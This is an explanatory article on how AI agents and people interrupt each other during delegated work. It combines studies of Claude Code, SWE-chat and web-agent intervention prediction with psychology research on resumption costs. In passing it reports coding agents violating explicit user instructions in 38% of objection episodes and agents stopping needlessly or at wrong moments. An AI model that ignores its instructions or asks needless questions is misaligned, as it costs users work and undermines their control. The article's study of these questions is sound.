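# When humans and AI agents should interrupt each other during delegated work

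## What counts as an interruption in delegated work?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or using websites. These tasks can take hours, and people turn to other things while the agent runs. Often, before the work is done, the agent needs information from the person or the person wants something changed. Psychologists have studied since the 1920s how people cope with interruptions. Most tests of how agents handle them date from 2025 and 2026.

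Suppose a woman at a retail company is writing a report on two years of sales and delegates the data analysis to an agent. The agent is to add up sales by quarter, save the totals in a spreadsheet she shares with a colleague in finance, and draw charts. She goes back to writing her introduction. The agent opens the data and finds that the company's financial year starts in February, so "first quarter" could mean January to March or February to April, and she didn't specify which. The agent can ask her, or it can pick one meaning and carry on. Half an hour later, she realizes she made a mistake. She asked for all sales, but her report covers only sales in shops, and the agent has been counting online orders too.

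### How an agent works

An agent works by running a model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a text, called the prompt, from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the person's request. The model then produces either a message for the person or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message without requesting a tool. For the sales analysis, the agent might list the files, open the sales table, write a short program to sum the sales, run it, see an error and fix it. The full sequence of an agent's actions on one task is called its trajectory.

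Sources define "turn" differently. Bolin uses it for everything from the person's message to the agent's reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Developer documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses it for a single pass through the loop. Anthropic's example of an agent fixing failing tests takes four turns by its own definition but one by Bolin's. A rate such as "one question every twenty turns" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. It is clearer to call a single pass a "step" and keep "turn" for everything from message to reply.

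Codex sends the model the entire conversation again at every step, including earlier tool results. Whatever the model needs to know has to be in that text or somewhere it can look it up with a tool. Each model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle in one call. When a conversation nears the limit, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents replace older material with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. If the writer explained in the first five minutes which quarters she meant, her explanation could be gone by the afternoon.

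Task state is everything produced or assumed so far in an unfinished task. Some of it is in the model's context, including the request, the plan, the output of each command, and perhaps an assumption that "quarter" means calendar quarter. The rest is outside the context, in program files, the shared spreadsheet, and any email the agent has sent. The context and the files can stop matching. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a person rewind to an earlier point and restore the code with or without the conversation. If they restore only the code, the conversation still describes edits that no longer exist. Rewinding also does not normally undo changes the person made by hand outside the tool.

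An agent's actions on a website may be impossible to undo. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which introduces a test of how agents handle interruptions during web tasks, stresses that clicks and typed entries leave lasting changes. The shared spreadsheet has the same problem. Once the colleague in finance has copied the wrong totals into her own budget, correcting the agent's files does not correct her budget.

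### Interruptions, escalations and interventions

An interruption occurs when another demand causes a worker to suspend unfinished work that they intend to resume. A phone call taken while driving is not an interruption in this sense, because the driver keeps driving. Someone who drops a report for good has changed tasks rather than been interrupted. The definition requires only an intention to resume because people do not always return to the work.

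An escalation is an agent's request to a person for information, a decision or an approval. The question about quarters is an escalation, and it arises because the writer's request is an underspecified task, one whose instructions leave out something needed to do it as intended. An approval prompt is an escalation in which the agent asks a person to permit one specific action, such as overwriting the shared spreadsheet, before taking it.

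Questions and approval prompts stop an agent's loop in different ways. When Codex has a question, the model writes it as an ordinary message, and the turn ends, returning control to the person. Bolin points out that a turn always ends with such a message, whether it answers the request or asks something back. A person who sees that the agent has stopped therefore has to read the message to know whether the agent has finished or is waiting for a reply. With an approval prompt, the model has already requested the action, and the surrounding program holds it back. If the person refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call. According to Anthropic, Claude then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

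An intervention is a person's action on a running agent: stopping it, giving it a new instruction or taking over. In Claude Code, a person can do this at any point in the loop, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. *When Users Change Their Mind* lists some reasons people would intervene: to examine partial results, correct errors or revise their goals. Examining results is a borderline case. If the writer opens the half-finished spreadsheet, looks and closes it, she has interrupted her own writing but has not intervened, because the analysis keeps running undisturbed.

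When a person sends a new instruction, Codex adds it to the end of the conversation and keeps what came before. After the writer's correction, the model's context holds her request for all sales, the totals the agent computed from it, and her instruction to count shops only. The model has to work out which of the earlier material still applies. The work on dates probably does, but the totals do not.

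Escalations and interventions also deal with different kinds of problems. An agent has a fair chance of noticing from the data that "quarter" has two meanings, but little chance of noticing that "all sales" was a slip, since it is a sensible request. An agent that asked more questions would have helped the writer with the quarters but probably not with the online orders, a mistake only she could catch.

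### One question, two tasks

In *Task Interruptions*, a review of the psychological research, Trafton and Monk divide an interruption into stages that they and others identified by watching people at work. A person is busy with a primary task when an alert arrives, such as a ringing phone or a colleague at the door. After a gap, she deals with the interrupting task, and after another gap, she resumes the primary task.

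Suppose the agent's question appears on the writer's screen at 10:00, when she is halfway through a sentence. She finishes the sentence and turns to the question after 20 seconds. Those 20 seconds are the interruption lag, the time between the signal that an interruption is coming and the start of dealing with it. She takes 90 seconds to read the question, check which quarters the finance department uses and type an answer. Then she goes back to her document, rereads the paragraph and types the next word 40 seconds after answering. Those 40 seconds are the resumption lag, the time between the end of the interruption and the first action back on the original task. She needs this time to recall what she was doing and decide what to do next. Trafton and Monk add that circumstances may have changed in the meantime, so the person has to replan. The agent's question can itself cause such a change.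 If the writer settles on financial quarters while answering, she may find that the sentence she finished beforehand is wrong.

The agent's analysis is also delayed, but at different times. If the agent does nothing while it waits, the analysis stops for 110 seconds, from 10:00 until the answer arrives. That includes the 20 seconds the writer takes to finish her sentence, which is her interruption lag, and the time she spends on the question. Her report stops only when she turns to the question. It resumes 130 seconds later, after the time she spends on the question and her resumption lag.

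A delay that suits the person can therefore hold up the agent's task. Deferral means holding a message until a better moment, such as a task boundary, a point where one part of a task has ended and the next has not begun. If the writer's software holds the question until she completes her introduction, she may find it easier to pick up her work afterwards, but the analysis could stand idle for half an hour. Bounded deferral sets a limit on the wait. Batching means collecting several messages and delivering them together, which interrupts her less often but makes the earliest question wait longer. How much these delays slow the agent's task depends on whether the agent has other work to do in the meantime. For example, it can clean the sales data before it learns what a quarter is, but it needs the answer to draw the charts.

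An interruption can also cause errors in either task. Trafton and Monk describe people who skip a step after an interruption because they believe they have already completed it. The writer might leave out a caveat she was about to add. The agent doesn't need to recall where it was in the way a person does, because it reads the conversation at the start of its next step. Its errors are more likely to come from what the conversation leaves out. The colleague in finance may have edited the spreadsheet during the wait, or the writer may have answered "calendar" without checking because she was keen to get back to her paragraph. If she was wrong, the agent will carry her mistake into every chart.

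An agent that never asks questions avoids these delays but risks summing every total over the wrong months. The benefit of asking is the question's value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if the agent has the answer before it acts. An intervention also interrupts both tasks. When the writer stops working on her report to say that only shops count, the report and the analysis both lose time, and the analysis now contains totals based on an instruction she has withdrawn.

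Most of the research behind Trafton and Monk's timeline concerns people at computers, so the stages should fit the writer well enough, but their measured lengths may not. Trafton and Monk say that how disruptive an interruption is depends partly on how the two tasks are related. A phone call or chat message often has nothing to do with the task it interrupts, while an agent's question concerns work that feeds directly into her report.

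### Handovers and early questions

Not every exchange between a person and an agent is an interruption. Anthropic's 2024 developer guide, *Building effective agents*, mentions that agents can pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they meet a blocker. The ambiguous quarter is a blocker. A checkpoint is usually a planned handover. If the writer had told the agent at the outset to show her the totals before drawing any charts, the agent would be stopping at the end of a part she had marked off rather than partway through one.

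It might still be an interruption for the writer. If the totals arrive while she is in the middle of a paragraph and she stops to look at them, she has suspended unfinished work, even if she carefully planned the stop. One has to check separately for each task whether somebody suspended it.

The same goes for a question that the agent asks before it starts. Suppose the agent replies within seconds, "Calendar or financial quarters?", while the writer is still looking at the window where she typed her request. She has not gone back to her report and the agent has not begun its analysis, so the question suspends no unfinished work except the delegating itself. If she sees the question ten minutes later, it may interrupt her writing even though the agent has still done nothing.

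### Longer tasks

This matters more as agents take on longer jobs. The AI evaluation group METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures that length by the time a human expert would need, and the agent itself may run for a much shorter or longer time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about one hour. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models have made rapid gains in abilities that bear on AI research and that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

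A time horizon is a better guide to how much work people can hand an agent at once than to how often they can leave the agent alone with it. METR scores its tasks by algorithm, but the writer's totals have no right answer until she says which quarters she means. In follow-up work, METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by algorithm.

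Long tasks also give a wrong assumption more time to spread. Anthropic warns developers that agents' autonomy creates the potential for compounding errors. For example, an agent that assumes calendar quarters in its first ten minutes and then runs for six hours has built nearly all of its work on a guess. If it asks only then, the writer may have finished with the report for the day, and the question will interrupt unrelated work.

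## How often do people and agents interrupt each other, and can it be predicted?

People who work with Claude Code interrupt it in roughly 5% to 9% of turns. The agent also stops to ask them questions, but Anthropic and a group at Stanford disagree on whether it does so more or less often than people interrupt it. These figures are averages over many short coding exchanges. Predicting the particular step at which someone will intervene is much harder, and a model trained to do so on web tasks missed almost four in five interventions.

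### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

The higher figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, some from Claude Code and some from its API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. The figures on interruptions come only from Claude Code, where the company could follow whole sessions. The researchers could not read the conversations for privacy reasons, so a Claude model judged how hard each task was and why each side had stopped. The researchers checked its judgements against internal data where they could.

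People with around ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced people interrupted it in around 9%. Experienced people were also more likely to use full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission each time. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in over 40%.

People who trust the agent more also stop it more. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. If the writer at the retail company has to approve every command, she can refuse when the agent proposes to overwrite the shared spreadsheet, so she rarely needs to stop it midway. Once she turns on auto-approval, she has to watch for trouble and interrupt.

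That is plausible, but the interruption rate could rise even if nobody watches more closely. Anthropic notes that experienced people may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Longer turns would also raise the rate. Someone who interrupts 5% of one-minute turns will, at the same rate per minute, interrupt nearly 10% of two-minute turns. The experienced people in the sample are also unusual. The study counted only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. These people may have supervised agents differently from the start.

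Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This need not contradict the other trend, which is measured as a share of turns rather than a count per session.

Anthropic also compared easy and hard tasks across 500,000 sessions. On the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. People interrupted more on complex tasks too, but the agent's questions increased faster. The study then drew a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and had Claude group the reasons. These were the most common:

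| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
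| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The listed reasons people interrupt add up to only 68% because the list omits rarer ones. In 14% of interruptions, the person already had enough help or wanted to do the next part themselves, so a count of interruptions is not a count of the agent's mistakes. The question about quarters in the writer's example belongs with the 13% of agent stops that clarify a request. Her message that only shops count would probably fall among the 5% of interruptions that change the requirements.

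The model asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some ability to tell when it is unsure but doesn't show that its questions are good. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may affect how often it asks.

### Later records from other developers

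*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from Stanford, analyses logs from open-source developers who agreed to share their sessions with coding agents. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from 589 people. The researchers looked at Claude Code alone to compare their results with Anthropic's study. People interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, and it asked for clarification in about 3%. Both rates stayed fairly steady from January to September.

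Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the agent stopped so much less often than Anthropic had reported. Part of the gap may come from definitions. Their example of a clarification is a call to Claude Code's question tool, which presents the person with options. If they counted only such calls, they missed any question that the agent wrote as ordinary text at the end of a turn. The samples also differ. Baumann and colleagues studied early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

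Developers object far more often after the agent has finished than while it is working. They answered about 46% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work, ten times the rate at which they interrupted. The 46% figure is rough, because a language model did the labelling and agreed with human judges on only 79% of a test sample.

People are more likely to interrupt agents at some points than at others. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to leave Plan Mode, although such actions make up only 0.1% of the total. Baumann and colleagues infer that people often read the finished plan and redirect the agent before it changes any code. Interrupting at this task boundary wastes little finished work.

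*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an early release of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which people objected to something the agent did. The agent had violated an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes and misread what the person wanted in 27%. Of the misreadings, 44% involved a gap in the instructions, or about 12% of all episodes. A question from the agent might have prevented those, but it would do little when an agent ignores an instruction it already has.

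All these rates depend on how the product works. In February, Claude Code asked permission for each action by default. Since August, the default on most plans has been auto mode, which spares people from reviewing each action by hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* cites as one reason for the change that people approve 97% of permission prompts, which may be a sign of approval fatigue. The February figures on auto-approval therefore describe an older version of the product.

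Developers can also have another agent answer some questions for the user. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a team of agents translated six programs from C to safe Rust and raised 125 escalations. An agent answering for the user settled 96 of them and forwarded the other 29 to the person, who spent roughly five minutes on each.

An agent that asks few questions can still spend a lot of time waiting. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, describes an October study by Anthropic of its own workforce. According to the post, the agent spent about 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person. This presumably includes time after the agent had finished a turn as well as time after a question.

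### Who steps in on web tasks, and why

If an agent could predict when a person was about to step in, it could ask at that point and otherwise keep working. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to build such an agent in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. They had 20 people aged between 20 and 30 each do 20 web tasks with an agent. Ten of the tasks were assigned, such as searching for nutritionist jobs in Ohio, and each participant chose the other ten. The 400 trajectories form a dataset called CowCorpus.

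The agent, CowPilot, works inside the Chrome browser. It highlights each action it proposes, such as a click, and the person can let it proceed, pause it or take over. The researchers count each unbroken run of steps by the person as one intervention. The assigned tasks took 8.7 steps on average, of which people did 1.6.

Participants stepped in for three kinds of reasons. Some corrected errors, such as when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for a product, or kept repeating an action that didn't work. Others had preferences the agent wasn't following, often because they had never stated them. For example, someone who asked for toothpaste might realize they wanted a particular brand only after seeing the agent pick a different one. Sometimes people helped with pages the agent couldn't operate, such as those with drop-down menus or captchas, or took control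 early to prevent a mistake they had seen before.

CowPilot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and current agents would probably need less help with menus. Better models are less likely to fix the toothpaste problem, because the person doesn't know what to specify until the agent gets it wrong.

Guo and colleagues then described each participant by four measures: how often they intervened, how much of the work they did, how late in the task they did it, and how often they gave control back. A clustering algorithm sorted the participants into four styles. "Takeover" users seldom intervened, usually did so late in the task, and tended to keep control. "Hands-on" users intervened often and passed control back and forth. "Hands-off" users let the agent run almost undisturbed. "Collaborative" users made short, selective interventions earlier in the task and consistently gave control back.

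These descriptions are useful, but I would not call them four natural types of person. The algorithm found four groups because the researchers set it to find four, and with 20 participants the groups average five people each.

### Predicting the next intervention

The researchers had a model decide at each step in CowCorpus whether to ask the user or let the agent continue. The model received the actions so far, a screenshot, a text description of the page's structure and the agent's proposed action. Asking was correct if the participant had intervened at that step, and continuing was correct otherwise. Guo and colleagues trained two openly available models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, on 1,247 steps and tested them on another 251. They excluded the Hands-off group, whose data contained no interventions.

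Training raised Gemma's accuracy at predicting interventions from 23.9% to 85.3%, and LLaVA's by 63.4 percentage points. These gains are less impressive than they look, because people intervened at only about 37 of the 251 test steps, so a program that never predicts an intervention would also score 85.3%. Gemma's accuracy was low before training because it predicted an intervention at nearly every step.

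The paper's percentages imply that the trained Gemma flagged 16 steps, was right about eight of them, and missed the other 29 interventions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples in its prompt and reasoning switched on, caught 21 of the 37 interventions but raised about 74 false alarms. Which model is better depends on how bad a missed intervention is compared with a needless question, but accuracy counts both errors equally.

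It also gives no credit for a near miss, so Guo and colleagues devised a Perfect Timing Score. For each real intervention, the formula is:

PTS = σ(c − α × Σd²) / σ(1)

Here c is 1 if the model predicted an intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise. Each false alarm before that step adds d², where d is the number of steps between them. The penalty α is 0.2. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Dividing by σ(1), about 0.731, gives a perfect prediction a score of 1.

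Suppose a person takes over at step 8, and the model predicts this correctly but also raises a false alarm at step 6. The distance is 2, so the penalty is 0.2 × 2² = 0.8, and 1 − 0.8 leaves 0.2. Since σ(0.2) is about 0.550, the score is 0.550/0.731, or about 0.75. If the false alarm were at step 3 instead, the penalty would be 5 and the score about 0.02.

An early alarm may not deserve such a heavy penalty. If the agent had gone wrong at step 3, a question there could have saved five steps of wasted work, so the right time to ask may be well before the person would have stepped in. The printed formula also doesn't match the paper's results. A model that never predicts an intervention has c = 0 and no false alarms, so its score under the formula is σ(0)/σ(1), or about 0.68. Its score in the results is 0, so the researchers presumably applied an extra rule for missed interventions.

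The trained Gemma had a reported score of 0.303, compared with 0.187 before training and 0.151 for a program that asks at every step. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.293 without any training on CowCorpus. With so few interventions in the test, a difference of 0.01 is too small to show that training gave Gemma better timing than a general model.

Adapting LLaVA to each style generally improved its timing for that style, except for Takeover, where the Hands-on version did better. The Takeover data had only 11 intervention steps to learn from.

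### The user study

Guo and colleagues added their predictors to the agent to create PlowPilot, which asks for the person's input only when it predicts that they will intervene. The researchers invited all 20 participants back, but only four came, so they recruited 12 new people. All 16 worked through the same kinds of task. Their ratings of PlowPilot averaged 36.8% higher than those for CowPilot across six questions on matters such as effort, control and speed. The average rating for whether they had finished faster than they would have alone rose from 4.05 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

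The researchers credit the whole improvement to the predictor, because they changed nothing else about the agent. I think the design is too weak for that conclusion. They did not assign people at random to the two versions, and the four who returned may have been those who liked the first one most. More importantly, PlowPilot asks less often than CowPilot, which asks the user about its proposed actions as it works. People might have been just as happy with an agent that asked as rarely as PlowPilot but at random moments. Comparing the two would show whether the timing of the questions contributed to the improvement.

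### Interventions that never came

Anthropic and Guo's group both recorded when people stepped in, which doesn't show when they should have. The prediction study carries this problem into its training by treating what each participant did as the correct answer.

If the writer never notices that her agent has used calendar quarters, the log records no intervention, and a model trained on it learns to continue without asking. If she notices only when the charts appear, the log records her intervention at that point, although the agent needed her answer before it added anything up.

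Hands-off users pose the same problem. They may have been satisfied with the agent or not paying attention, and a count of their interventions can't show which. A predictor that adapted to their style would lead the agent never to ask them anything, even though its questions would be most useful to the inattentive users.

In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the analysts can't have agreed so often simply because the agent had found the better option. Some of the choices had more than one reasonable answer, so agreeing was not necessarily a mistake. But the result means that a person's failure to object is weak evidence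 that they would have made the same choice themselves.

Field records miss other cases. Tang and colleagues count only objections that people typed, so they miss people who silently discarded the agent's work or fixed it by hand. SWE-chat omits sessions where the developer abandoned all the output, because the logging tool shares a session only when the developer saves code from it.

Asking people what they want helps a little. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The same share wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check-in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code. Among those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. But people can report only the misunderstandings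 they noticed. Somebody has to find the rest by checking the finished work independently, or by setting a task with a necessary fact missing and seeing whether anyone asks for it.

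## What does an interruption cost the person?

An agent that asked more questions would catch some problems that people overlook, but each question would interrupt the person's other work. In laboratory experiments, people usually need an extra second or two to restart a task after a short interruption, and they are often more likely to resume at the wrong step. Office workers stay away from an interrupted task for 20 minutes or more on average, but they spend much of that time on other work. People often claim that refocusing takes 23 minutes, but they are counting the whole absence as recovery time.

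### How a suspended goal fades

Most of the laboratory work tests a theory called memory for goals, which Altmann and Trafton published in 2002. In the theory, a goal is an intention to do something, even something as small as clicking a particular button next. Each goal in memory has a level of activation, roughly how readily it comes to mind, and the most active goal directs what the person does. A goal is more active if the person has used it recently or often.

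Suppose the writer is about to compare this spring's sales with last year's when the agent's question arrives. Her goal of making the comparison starts to lose activation as soon as she turns to the question, quickly at first and then more slowly. She can slow the loss by keeping the comparison in mind while she answers, but only if the question leaves her enough attention. Other goals, such as writing the sentence she has just finished, are still partly active. To resume, she has to make the comparison more active than these again, and the time this takes accounts for the resumption lag. If another goal is more active when she returns, she will follow that one instead and perhaps start rewriting the finished sentence.

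When the work has a fixed order, she also has to remember which step she was on. She may know that she is describing eight quarters in turn but not whether she has done the fifth. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick propose in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* that while a person attends to one step, activation spreads from it to the next. An interruption takes attention off the current step and stops this spread, so the next step comes to mind less easily afterwards.

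### Fading or suppression?

A rival explanation is that people actively suppress the old task to concentrate on the new one, which psychologists call inhibition, and then have to overcome that suppression when they return. The evidence comes from experiments in which people switch rapidly among three simple tasks. They are typically slower on the final A in the sequence A, B, A than in C, B, A, which suggests that they suppressed A when they switched to B.

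*Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same pattern after interruptions. In three online experiments, each with 48 people analysed, participants made three or four judgments about digits in a fixed order. These included the digit's colour, whether it was odd or even, and whether it was above or below five. Sometimes an extra digit appeared before the third step, and participants had to judge whether it was close to or far from five before continuing.

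In some blocks the third step repeated the second, and in others it was a different judgement. People resumed faster when they had to repeat the step, by 138, 159 and 201 milliseconds in the three experiments. This fits the idea that the last step keeps some activation during the interruption. If people suppressed the step they had just left, they should have been slower to resume when they had to repeat it.

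In the first two experiments, the repeating sequence used only two kinds of judgement, so people had less to remember. The third experiment removed that difference, and the same advantage appeared. Hirsch and colleagues still don't rule out inhibition, because they tested only the last step before the interruption, and people could suppress the task as a whole while that step stays active. In other research, repeating a step immediately has also weakened signs of inhibition, and their uninterrupted sequences sometimes required such repetition.

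People are slower to resume after longer interruptions, which is another reason to favour fading over suppression. Suppression that wore off with time would make them quicker to resume after longer ones.

### Losing one's place in under three seconds

Altmann and colleagues studied how short an interruption can be and still do harm. They taught 300 students a seven-step task whose steps follow the letters of the word UNRAVEL. At each step, the student makes a choice about a letter and a digit on the screen. At U, the student reports whether one of them is underlined or in italics; at N, whether the letter is near to or far from the start of the alphabet; and at R, whether one of the characters is red or yellow. After L, the cycle starts again.

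Each answer has its own key, so the researchers could tell which step a student believed they were on and separate sequence errors, in which a student performed the wrong step, from wrong answers at the right step.

About every six steps, a box replaced the task and the student had to type a few characters into it. Two hundred students typed four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average. The other hundred typed two letters, which took 2.8 seconds. These were the rates of sequence errors:

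| Length of interruption | First step after it | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

Interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled the error rate, and interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled it. That is one extra error for every 25 of the longer interruptions, or for every 43 of the shorter ones. The rate was back to normal by the second step after an interruption.

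The interrupted students lost their place in the sequence but could still do each step as well as before. When they were on the right step, they gave no more wrong answers than usual. If the interruptions had dulled their attention in general, the students should also have misapplied the rules more often, for instance by misjudging a letter's position in the alphabet.

They also barely slowed down. The first step after a 4.4-second interruption took 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73, and the 2.8-second interruptions had no measurable effect on speed. A person can therefore resume promptly at the wrong point, and measuring only the resumption lag would make that interruption look almost harmless.

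Memory fading over time cannot fully explain the result for the shorter interruptions, which lasted about 2.8 seconds, because an ordinary step of the task took about as long. Altmann and colleagues therefore think it matters that an interruption takes attention away from the sequence altogether. The content of the typing seems to matter less, since letters and digits were equally disruptive.

### Length, difficulty and frequency

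Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, measured how the resumption lag grows with the length of an interruption. Students programmed a simulated video recorder with a mouse. Every few seconds the recorder vanished, and they had to follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the cursor for between 3 and 58 seconds. This formula closely fits the average lags, in milliseconds:

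lag = 1032 + 189.4 × ln(t)

Here t is the length of the interruption in seconds and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives a lag of 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 seconds after 13 seconds and 1.80 seconds after 58 seconds. Each doubling of the length adds about 0.13 seconds, so the lag grows more slowly as interruptions get longer.

This may explain why some older studies found that the length of an interruption had no effect. Monk and colleagues discuss 1989 experiments in which Gillie and Broadbent interrupted a computer game for 30 seconds or nearly three minutes, and neither interruption harmed performance. Most of the fading has already happened by 30 seconds. Gillie and Broadbent also measured performance over the whole game, which can hide a delay of a second or two.

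In another experiment, Monk and colleagues varied the difficulty of the interruption. The lag averaged 1.32 seconds after a blank screen, 1.61 after the aeroplane task, and 1.79 after a memory task in which students compared each spoken letter with the one before. The memory task left them little attention for rehearsing what they had been doing. Each extra second of it added 39 milliseconds to the lag, compared with 11 for the blank screen. However, each group had only 12 students, and the length of the aeroplane task had no reliable effect, unlike in the two earlier experiments.

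Radović and Manzey (2019), in *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, found larger effects. They extended the UNRAVEL task to eight steps, with the German acronym WORTKLAU, and interrupted people for 6 or 30 seconds with a demanding memory task. In their first experiment, with 65 people, the next step took 2.0 seconds longer than usual after short interruptions and 3.7 seconds longer after long ones. In the second, with 19 people, it took 2.1 and 4.2 seconds longer. In both experiments, people made sequence errors after 6% to 7% of the short interruptions and 22% to 23% of the long ones, compared with 1% to 2% without interruptions.

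According to Monk's formula, lengthening an interruption from 6 to 30 seconds should add only 0.3 seconds to the lag, but here it added about two seconds. Differences between the screens may explain part of the gap. The video recorder kept its highlighted buttons and cursor position, which hinted at where students had been, while the WORTKLAU screen looks the same at every step. The harder memory task probably contributed too.

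How often interruptions come also matters. Radović and three co-authors (2026) gave 89 people a five-step task and interrupted them 24, 72 or 214 times in a session, for about seven seconds each time. People interrupted 214 times resumed in 1.68 seconds, compared with 2.34 for those interrupted 24 times, and made sequence errors 4% of the time rather than 13.7%. But they worked more slowly between interruptions, taking 1.46 seconds per step rather than 1.05.

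The researchers suggest that people who expect interruptions keep themselves prepared, perhaps by making a more careful mental note of each step, and that this effort slows the rest of their work. Practice also has an effect. When they compared only the first 23 interruptions in each group, the difference in resumption speed disappeared, but the difference in errors remained.

Earlier studies of how often people are interrupted have conflicting results, partly because they measured different things. Radović cites a 1999 experiment by Speier and colleagues in which people took longer over a problem and made more errors with 12 interruptions than with four. This is compatible with the newer result, because each interruption may be less disruptive as people get used to them, while the total disruption still rises because there are more of them and the work in between slows down.

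### Why office studies find minutes

*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) reports on two weeks of computer logs from 27 people at Microsoft, showing which windows they used and when email and chat alerts arrived. After switching to the program that had sent an alert, people took 8 to 10 minutes on average to return to any of the windows they had left. They then took another 11 to 17 minutes to resume the interrupted task, which Iqbal and Horvitz defined as spending more than 15 seconds in its window.

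While people were away, they opened and wrote emails about seven times as often per minute as before the alert. On the way back, they cycled through several open programs. The logs don't measure how much of this was useful, but people would have had to answer some of those emails anyway.

Individual times also varied widely around the averages. When people responded to an email alert at once, the return phase averaged under 17 minutes, with a standard deviation of over 27 minutes. A few very long absences must have pulled the average up, so the typical absence was probably shorter. After 27% of alerts, people stayed away for more than two hours from the window they had been using.

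Alerts may not be the reason these absences last so long. When people let an alert pass and switched away several minutes later, apparently by choice, they stayed away about as long as when they responded at once. Iqbal and Horvitz had no comparison period without alerts, so they could not measure how often the same people would have switched away anyway.

Adding up these absences would also overstate the time lost. Multiplying the study's 10,234 alerts by the average absences gives about 3,900 hours, but the software recorded only 2,267 hours of activity. Many of the absences must therefore overlap, with a new alert arriving while the person was still away because of an earlier one.

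The "23 minutes" figure comes from similar research by Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine. In *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), Mark, Gonzalez and Harris observed 24 office workers, who took about 25 minutes on average to return to interrupted work and typically did more than two other activities in between. In a 2006 interview with Gallup's management journal, Mark gave an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds and said people did about two other tasks first. Both averages count only work that people resumed the same day.

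This figure is the time from leaving a piece of work to coming back to it, including the interruption and anything else the person did in between. Popular articles have since misreported it as the time a person needs to regain concentration. The 2005 study also counted times when people interrupted themselves.

The laboratory and office figures differ mainly because they time different things:

| Study | What it timed | Average |
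|---|---|---|
| Monk and colleagues | From the end of the interruption to the first click | 1.2 to 1.8 seconds |
| Radović and Manzey | Extra time for the first step after the interruption | 2.0 to 4.2 seconds |
| Iqbal and Horvitz | From leaving the task to opening any suspended window | 8 to 10 minutes |
| Iqbal and Horvitz | From the first signs of returning to settled work on the task | 11 to 17 minutes |
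| Mark and colleagues (2005) | From leaving the work to returning to it the same day | About 25 minutes |

Fading memory alone is unlikely to explain the office figures. Monk and colleagues tested no interruption longer than a minute, but if their formula held for ten minutes, the lag would be only 2.2 seconds. Complex office work surely takes longer to resume than a task on a video recorder, and the people Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed described difficulty restoring the context of their tasks. Still, no study here separates the time lost to that difficulty from the time people spent on other things.

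### When interruptions do no harm

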